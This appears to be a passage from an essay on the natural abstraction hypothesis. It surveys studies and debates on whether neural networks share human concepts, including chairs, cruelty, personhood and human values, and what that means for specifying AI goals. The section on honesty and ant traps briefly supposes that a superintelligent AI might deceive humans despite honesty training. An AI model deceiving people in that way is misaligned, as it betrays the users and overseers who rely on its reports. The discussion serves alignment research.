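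The groupings that a network learns easily may still differ from ours. In *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026), adults and vision networks learned a word from varied examples of a broad category, such as vehicles, and then judged whether it applied to other things. The adults wrongly extended the word to something from an unrelated category in only 97 of 28,800 judgements. DINOv2-base, a network that learned from pictures without labels, did so in 20 of 48 cases, and accepted a turtle as a vehicle. Another network, OpenCLIP, did so in only one of 48. The networks' error rates depend partly on the rule for converting similarity into a yes or no, and this rule was particularly permissive for DINOv2-base.

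People and networks also differ in when they keep using a name for an object whose appearance has been altered. In *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026), people were more willing to keep the name of a familiar kind of thing than a name they had just learned for a new object. This difference was much smaller for the models. The reason is probably that people think a familiar category depends on something deeper than appearance, as Kripke and Putnam argued about gold, while the models' answers depend mostly on visual similarity.

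Neural networks may also match human concepts more closely when those concepts refer to concrete things. *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) reports that models often matched people's colour choices for foods, animals and plants, such as a banana or a pig. They did much worse with abstract concepts such as danger and hope, and also with "tractor", perhaps because tractors can be painted any colour.

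### Human photographs and human text

Agreement between networks and people is weak evidence that our categories are natural if the networks learned those categories from us. People decide what to photograph, usually place a whole object near the middle of the frame, and write the captions. Text contains human categories even more directly. A visitor could learn from the Kalam of New Guinea to classify the cassowary separately from other birds, but this would not show that the distinction is natural.

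This objection still holds after correcting for chance. The correction removes agreement that would appear between unrelated representations, but training on human data creates a real relation between them. This applies even to a network that learns only from pictures and one that learns only from text, because photographs and captions both record what people found worth noticing.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that networks will also tend to develop similar representations if they are trained on similar hard tasks and find minimal solutions. If a being with other interests chose the tasks, the easiest solution might use different categories.

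The word-learning experiment gives limited evidence about the influence of human labels. OpenCLIP learned from captions, and a vision transformer that learned from human labels never extended a word to an unrelated category. Two networks that learned without labels or captions, DINOv2-base and MAE, made this mistake in 20 and 23 of 48 cases. But the smaller version of DINOv2 made it in only 6, fewer than the 8 for SigLIP, which also learned from captions. CVCL, which learned from a camera on a young child's head and the speech the child heard, made it in 14. The networks differ in too many other ways for the experiment to isolate the effect of labels.

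A better test would use data that people had neither selected nor described, such as recordings from cameras at random locations. DINOv2 does not qualify, because people took the photographs it learned from. If a network trained on such recordings still grouped oaks with pines and separated trees from the ground, shared human data would be a much less convincing explanation for the match with human concepts. Failure would be harder to interpret. A network that learned from radar or sonar might lack the information needed to form our categories, just as touch alone cannot reveal colour.

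Philosophers have raised a further objection that would remain even if the networks learned from non-human data. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores cannot solve the *disjunction problem*. If an internal state occurs in response to both trees and convincing plastic trees, it could represent either "tree" or "tree or plastic copy". Two networks that group the copies with real trees might agree perfectly, but this would not show which concept either has.

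*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations in different networks have similar structures, but rejects the further claim that they converge on reality. Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint of this convergence as a probability distribution over events in the world. The 2026 paper objects that this distribution is not itself a representation, so it is unclear what it would mean for representations to converge to it.

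Someone who wants to give an existing AI system a goal about trees may not need to know why its concept of a tree resembles ours. A concept learned from human photographs could be as useful as one that any mind would discover. The reason matters if the system later learns mostly from its own experience, because human data would then no longer keep its concepts close to ours.

### Older models and more capable ones

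Most of the evidence comes from models that are no longer among the most capable. Gröger et al. and You et al. ran their main tests on language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families and vision models such as DINOv2 and CLIP, all released by 2023. Jha et al. used text models from 2021 to 2025, but paired the newest and largest, based on Qwen3, with only one other model. Shani et al. included models with up to 72 billion parameters, but could not include GPT-5 or Claude because outsiders have no access to their internal vectors. Researchers can still ask such models questions about olives and vehicles, but these test a model's answers, not the representations behind them.

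The trend that Huh and colleagues found suggests that newer models agree with one another more. But this might not continue, according to a participant in the discussion of Wentworth's essay. Human concepts let people predict the world with a certain amount of error, and an AI that needs much smaller errors may have to use different concepts. It could still understand people by modelling their flawed picture of the world, while using its own concepts to make predictions. If so, networks could become more like us until they reach human ability, then diverge as they exceed it. Tests on networks that predict the world no better than people do could not rule this out.

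## How far aims and values shape the categories

A mind might lack human concepts because it predicts the world better than people do and has outgrown them, or because it has different goals and never formed them. In the maze experiments, people mostly kept in mind the obstacles that mattered for reaching their goal. If categories depend heavily on goals, two minds may need to share some goals before they can share concepts, which would be a problem for anyone who hopes to use shared concepts to specify goals.

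How much aims shape categories depends partly on how much a mind can store. Suppose a tree is equally likely to be an oak or a maple, and its soil is equally likely to be wet or dry, independently of the species. If a timber merchant and a gardener can each remember only one bit about the tree, the merchant will remember the species and the gardener the soil. If they can each remember two bits, both can remember both facts. Real minds can't store everything, so their aims always have some influence.

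### Pressure and the position of one particle

In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Soto (2024) discusses with Wentworth how far aims and values shape categories, using a gas as the example. Soto suggests that people find pressure useful because they care about large-scale patterns and are such patterns themselves. Someone who cared only about the exact position of one particle would have no use for pressure.

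Wentworth disagrees. Suppose this person measures the gas now and wants to predict where the particle will be much later. In ordinary air, each collision multiplies any error in a molecule's position by at least a hundred. An error of a trillionth of a molecule's width grows to the full width after about six collisions, which take roughly a billionth of a second. Soon, the only things the person could realistically have measured that still help with the prediction are large-scale quantities such as pressure, temperature and volume. Even these don't help much, though the volume limits where the particle can be.

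Soto replies that pressure gives no information about where in the box the particle is, so someone who cares only about the particle's position has no reason to track pressure. Wentworth answers that observers can't freely choose what to track, because their senses and instruments limit which states they can tell apart. They can only choose which of their observations to ignore. If someone cares about a digit of the particle's position that they can't predict at all, the best summary for their purpose is empty.

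Soto concludes that natural concepts depend on the observer's senses, and may also depend on the observer's goals if a concept has to summarise only what matters for one variable. Wentworth accepts this, but he thinks some goals give a mind reason to learn about almost everything. He compares having such goals to playing a game in which the players find out how to win only near the end. Until then, they do best to gather resources, information and tools that will be useful whatever the winning condition is. An agent with goals like this learns many concepts and can pick up others when it needs them. Wentworth thinks people are such agents, so if an AI developed a goal about some obscure molecular pattern, people could understand the pattern once they paid attention to it.

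Soto finds it reasonable that differences in senses would matter less as minds become more capable. For example, people can't see infrared light, but they have built cameras that detect it. Soto would still like quantitative arguments for how much minds converge. One could define a natural concept as a good summary for most observers and goals, but this definition would be of little use if observers differed widely.

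Wentworth's comparison with the game is a good reason to think that capable minds can learn one another's concepts, but a weaker reason to think they will already share them. Wentworth does, however, expect a capable AI to keep track of most general facts about humans.

### Two programs on the same grid

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood defends a stronger view than Soto's, arguing that when two systems share concepts, it is almost entirely because the systems are alike rather than because the world divides up that way.

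A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue", someone on an isolated island will not have the concept "laptop", and a tarantula lacks the mental capacity to learn about Bulgaria from history lectures. Harwood expects defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis to reply that systems need similar senses, surroundings and mental capacities to form the same concepts, but thinks they need similar goals too. With so many conditions, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

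Harwood's argument about goals uses a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white squares. A program moves a cursor around the grid and can flip the colour of the square under the cursor. The program has to be short, so it can't list what to do on each square. Program A gets a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. Program B gets a point for every black square in the central four-by-four block and every white square on the rim. Harwood expects A to develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B to develop "centre" and "rim", though both work on the same grid with the same limits.

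Neither pair of concepts helps in working out the other. Eight of the 18 squares in each half are central, so knowing which half a square is in provides no information about whether it is central. A board that gives A a perfect score of 36 gives B 18 points, which is what B could expect from a random board.

One reader of the essay suggests letting both programs play on the same board. Their target colours are the same on 18 squares, but on the other 18 each program would keep undoing the other's work. Learning "centre" and "rim" would then help A predict what B will do. In this way, concepts that came from one agent's goals become part of the environment other agents need to understand.

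Another reader defends the hypothesis more directly. This reader agrees that the systems need similar surroundings, but thinks capable ones can converge on the same concepts without similar senses or goals. If differing goals kept them from converging, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. But the goals must reward general ability, and the systems must acquire it. A less capable system may use only some of the natural concepts, and its goals will affect which ones. A system could also avoid natural concepts by simulating everything in full detail, but this would take an enormous amount of computation.

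On this account, the grid game is not a counterexample, because neither program needs much general ability to win. But this reply makes the hypothesis harder to test. Without an independent measure of capability, a defender can explain any failure to converge by saying that at least one of the two systems was not capable enough.

Harwood also discusses the dance honeybees use to tell one another where flowers are. People have learned what the dance means, which seems to support the hypothesis. Harwood objects that they learned it only because some wanted to understand bees, and that it took years of study. If minds converge only when one sets out to learn the other's concepts, it is misleading to say that they converge "naturally". One reader replies that some concepts are more natural than others. Different cultures have measured in metres, yards and cubits, so none of these units is natural,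 but all of them measure distance.

Harwood suggests two ways to make progress. Alex Altair, who discussed the argument with Harwood, proposed the first, which is to measure how much concepts change when goals change. If small changes in goals made little difference, and only very strange goals led to very different concepts, the hypothesis would still be interesting. Harwood had not found any work on this. The second is to try to prove that an agent can't achieve a goal any better than chance unless the goal can be stated in natural concepts. Harwood asked readers whether anyone had attempted such a proof.

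### What chairs have in common

A reader of *A Test Suite for Concepts* doubted that "chair" is a natural category because chairs exist for people to sit on. Trees don't depend on human use in this way, since they grew long before anyone wanted shade.

A category based on use can still be precise. The psychologist James Gibson used the word *affordances* for the actions that an object makes possible for a particular animal. William Warren reported in 1984 that short and tall men both judged a step climbable if it was no higher than about 88% of their leg length. "Suitable for sitting" could similarly be a function of an object's height, shape and strength and of a person's body. Anyone with the right measurements could calculate it, even if they never sat down.

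So a concept can depend on human bodies without depending on who is observing. Human interests don't determine whether a particular stool will hold a particular person, but they explain why people pay attention to this relation and not to countless others, much as promiscuous realism would suggest.

Chairs also form a pattern that others could discover. An alien exploring an abandoned city would find many objects with a flat surface about 45 centimetres above the floor. After measuring some, the alien could predict the dimensions of others, and might even estimate the length of a human's lower leg. As with the two programs on one board, human aims have produced patterns that a mind with other aims has reason to notice.

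The alien's category might not match ours exactly. It might include low tables and leave out beanbags. A dog's categories might differ even more. One reader of *A Test Suite for Concepts* mentions research suggesting that people tend to group things by shape while dogs rely more on size and texture. If so, a dog might group an armchair with a sofa and a wooden stool with a crate.

People have to decide whether "chair" means something made for sitting or something good for sitting. A boulder beside a trail may be good for sitting, while a chair in a museum may be too fragile to sit on. If the goal is to provide chairs for tired hikers, only the second meaning fits it.

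### Concepts that contain a judgement

We can identify a chair without approving or disapproving of it, but this is much harder with cowardice or cruelty. The moral philosopher Bernard Williams called such concepts *thick* in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). When we call someone a coward, we describe how they respond to danger and usually also criticise them. Williams held that how people apply thick concepts depends on what the world is like, and that these concepts also guide what people do. *Thin* concepts such as "good" and "right" guide action too, but they describe much less.

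Philosophers disagree about whether the description in a word like "cowardly" can be separated from the judgement. R. M. Hare thought it could. On this view, "cowardly" might mean roughly "avoids danger when others are relying on them", with disapproval added. A machine could then learn the descriptive part much as it learns "tree", and its designers could specify the disapproval separately.

John McDowell doubted that people can always learn to apply a value-laden category without understanding the values behind it. Someone who had no idea why people object to cruelty might be unable to tell which new cases count as cruel. Teasing a friend, ignoring a letter and telling someone the exact truth can each be cruel in some circumstances and kind in others. The cruel cases may have nothing in common, apart from being judged cruel, that would help an outsider recognize new ones.

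Cruelty can still depend on the physical facts. If two situations are identical in every physical detail, including the brains of everyone involved, it is hard to see how only one could be cruel. In that case H(cruel | microstate) is zero, as it is for "tree", so some function maps physical states to "cruel". If McDowell is right, though, that function may have no manageable definition in neutral terms, and a mind that looked only for short descriptions of the physical world might never find it.

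Williams thought that an outsider could learn to use a community's thick concepts without adopting its values. A perceptive anthropologist, for example, could predict when members would apply a concept by imagining their point of view. An AI might likewise learn to predict what people call cruel without wanting to avoid cruelty. But if it did so only by modelling what people would think, it would miss a cruel act that nobody recognised as cruel, just as the human simulator misses a hidden theft.

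### Whether a chimpanzee is a person

Whom people count as a person affects whom they protect, even though "person" sounds more neutral than "cruel". Arbital suggests that "Is a chimpanzee truly a person?" is really a question about whether we should care a lot about chimpanzees.

Chimpanzees have a smaller frontal cortex than humans. They can work out how to get what they want, and they have empathy, but they lack recursive language, in which phrases can contain other phrases of the same kind. To apply a goal about persons to minds described this way, someone has to redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities.

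Suppose one definition of a person requires all three abilities (planning, empathy and recursive language), another requires any two, and the last counts each ability as one third of a person. A typical adult human scores 1 on all three definitions and a rock scores 0, so we can't use the clearest examples to work out which definition is right. A chimpanzee scores 0 on the first, 1 on the second and two thirds on the last. A programmer who chose among the definitions for technical convenience would also be deciding how much chimpanzees matter.

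Newborn babies have no recursive language, and some adults lose theirs after a stroke. Anyone who chose the first definition to exclude chimpanzees would also exclude these people, probably without meaning to.

People consider many things when they decide how much to care about chimpanzees, and Arbital cites this as a sign of how complicated the values behind such a redefinition can be.

Any method that picks definitions purely by how well they predict may miss distinctions that matter to our values. For example, the size of the frontal cortex might be an excellent guide to which animals can learn to plan a journey, but it would not follow that the same measure shows which animals it is wrong to hurt.

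### Honesty and traps for ants

Another reader of *A Test Suite for Concepts* proposes adding "honesty" to its list of examples. Many researchers want AI systems to be honest, but this reader is unsure whether the concept would make sense to a superintelligent agent pursuing a goal.

The reader gives the example of an ant trap, which deceives ants into carrying poison back to their nest as if it were food. Yet we would hardly call the person who set the trap dishonest. The reader suggests that honesty applies only to communication, and that we don't think of ants as agents we communicate with. But a superintelligence might not think of humans that way either. If honesty makes sense only between agents of similar ability who trade with one another, training an AI to be honest might not stop it from deceiving people.

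The lack of communication can't fully explain why the trap seems acceptable. Suppose it also gave off the scent that ants use to mark a trail to food. The trap would then be sending ants a false message using their own signal, but most people would probably still not call its owner dishonest. Whether the owner owes ants the truth seems to matter more than whether the trap sends them a message.

Someone else in the discussion compares two kinds of deception in war. An ambush deceives the enemy, but most people would hesitate to call it dishonest. Waving a white flag to lure the enemy into a trap is dishonest, because both sides benefit from having a reliable way to surrender. The comparison comes closer to a neutral definition, in which dishonesty means abusing a signal that both sides have reason to keep trustworthy. People and AI systems may well have reason to keep some signals trustworthy,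 so the definition could apply to them, but only while both sides benefit.

Another reply is that the word "dishonest" already includes disapproval, as "pest" and "contamination" do. An ambush is sometimes right, and that alone will make people resist calling it dishonest, however well it fits the rest of the definition. If this is correct, people who disagree about whether a war is just may also disagree about who was dishonest in it, even when they agree about everything that happened.

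### Examples at the easy end

Duleba's *A Test Suite for Concepts* lists concepts ranging from balls to monogamy and consciousness because research on natural latents had mostly covered the easier examples. Duleba also finds the link between the mathematics and the examples too vague, and wants to work through each example slowly.

The list leaves out verbs, adjectives and mathematical concepts for now, and Duleba admits that it is too short, since it has nothing about how parts make up a whole, for example. Duleba also avoids a complete classification because the structure of the world should determine which kinds of concept there are. The follow-up, *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, explains why the theory uses probabilities and what it means by a "latent".

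Monogamy shows why the later examples are harder. For a ball, the observables could be views from two sides, either of which is enough to identify it. For monogamy, they could be two separate months in a couple's life. But a month in which neither partner sees anyone else could mean that they have agreed to be faithful or just that they had no opportunity. A single month therefore isn't enough to tell whether they are monogamous, so the concept fails the redundancy condition. Longer periods would help, but someone would still have to decide whether monogamy depends on what the couple do or what they have promised.

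With consciousness, it is unclear even which observables to choose. People disagree about whether behaviour, brain activity or anything else an outsider can measure is enough to show that something is conscious.

### Too many concepts of human values

"Human values" would be even harder to add to the list. If it were a natural concept, people and a capable AI might both have it, and developers would only have to point the AI at its own version. One worry is that no such concept exists. *Take 4*, an essay in Steiner's *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar* (2022), raises the opposite worry, that there may be too many such concepts.

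Steiner argues that people talk about one another in many ways, several of which include something called "human values". If none of these concepts is natural, the plan fails. But if one is natural, most of the others probably are too, and there might even be no sharp boundaries between them. Developers would then have to choose their examples very carefully to show which concept they meant.

A smoker might buy cigarettes every day, say they want to quit, enjoy each cigarette, and yet be someone who would decide on reflection that smoking wasn't worth the risk. We could define the smoker's values as what they choose, what they say they want, what they enjoy, or what they would endorse on reflection. Each definition helps predict something about the smoker. Under all four, the smoker would rather not lose a hand, so examples like that can't show an AI which definition its developers mean.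 Only cases where the definitions give different answers can show this, and developers may not think of the right ones.

*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies that some concepts are more natural than others. A concept is more natural if more learning methods, especially efficient ones, favour it and if it is easier to locate within efficient models of the world. AI systems should tend to use the most natural concept in any group of similar ones. The reply defines "ideal values" as those that fully informed people would be happy for a powerful system to pursue. Its guess is that the "minimal latents" of ideal values are the most natural concept, rather than ideal values. Its author later describes these minimal latents as a minimal model of what different accounts of human values have in common.

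A commenter objects that this concedes Steiner's point, since an AI would learn something other than the values we want it to pursue. The author answers that an AI could still pursue the minimal model without causing an existential catastrophe, but gives no argument for this. The objection seems right. The four accounts of the smoker may all include not wanting to lose a hand, but what they share doesn't settle whether the smoker should be free to smoke. An AI that pursued only the shared part would have no reason to protect anything on which the accounts differ.

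Steiner's argument matters less if the AI has a narrower task. One commenter on *Take 4* suggests that an AI could solve a single technical problem and then shut down safely. It would need to understand what counts as an unwanted side effect, but would not need a complete account of human values.

### What people value and how much they value it

Wentworth distinguishes the claim that the *things* people value, such as trees and friends, are natural abstractions from the claim that human values themselves are a natural abstraction. In a comment on an essay from December 2021, he said that his earlier estimate of about 70% had been for the first claim together with the natural abstraction hypothesis, and that he would now say at least 85%. He was less certain about the second claim, mainly because values can differ so much between distant cultures.

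In the notation of the pointers problem, where a person's utility is u(λ), the first claim is about the inputs λ and the second is about the function u. Suppose two people judge a curfew by its effects on liberty and safety, using the formula

u = w · liberty + (1 − w) · safety.

They agree that the town would score 2 for liberty and 9 for safety with the curfew, and 8 and 5 without it. If one person's *w* is 0.3, the curfew is worth 6.9 and its absence 5.9, so this person supports it. If the other's is 0.6, the curfew is worth 4.8 and its absence 6.8, so that person opposes it. They share both concepts and agree on every fact, but they value liberty and safety differently.

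The second claim seems less likely to be true even apart from cultural differences. Wentworth thinks natural concepts form a discrete set, so two people can't have slightly different notions of snow, although they may define the word differently. But the weight *w* could be any number between 0 and 1, and, as with the bias of a coin, nothing in the theory singles out one value as natural.

Wentworth's distinction works well for trees, because people can agree about which things are trees before they decide how much trees matter. It is harder to apply to thick concepts such as liberty. One of the two people might say that the curfew barely reduces liberty, because nobody is free while they are afraid to go out at night. The other might say that this confuses liberty with safety. They would then disagree about the score of 2 as well as the weight, and no measurement of the town would show which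 was right.
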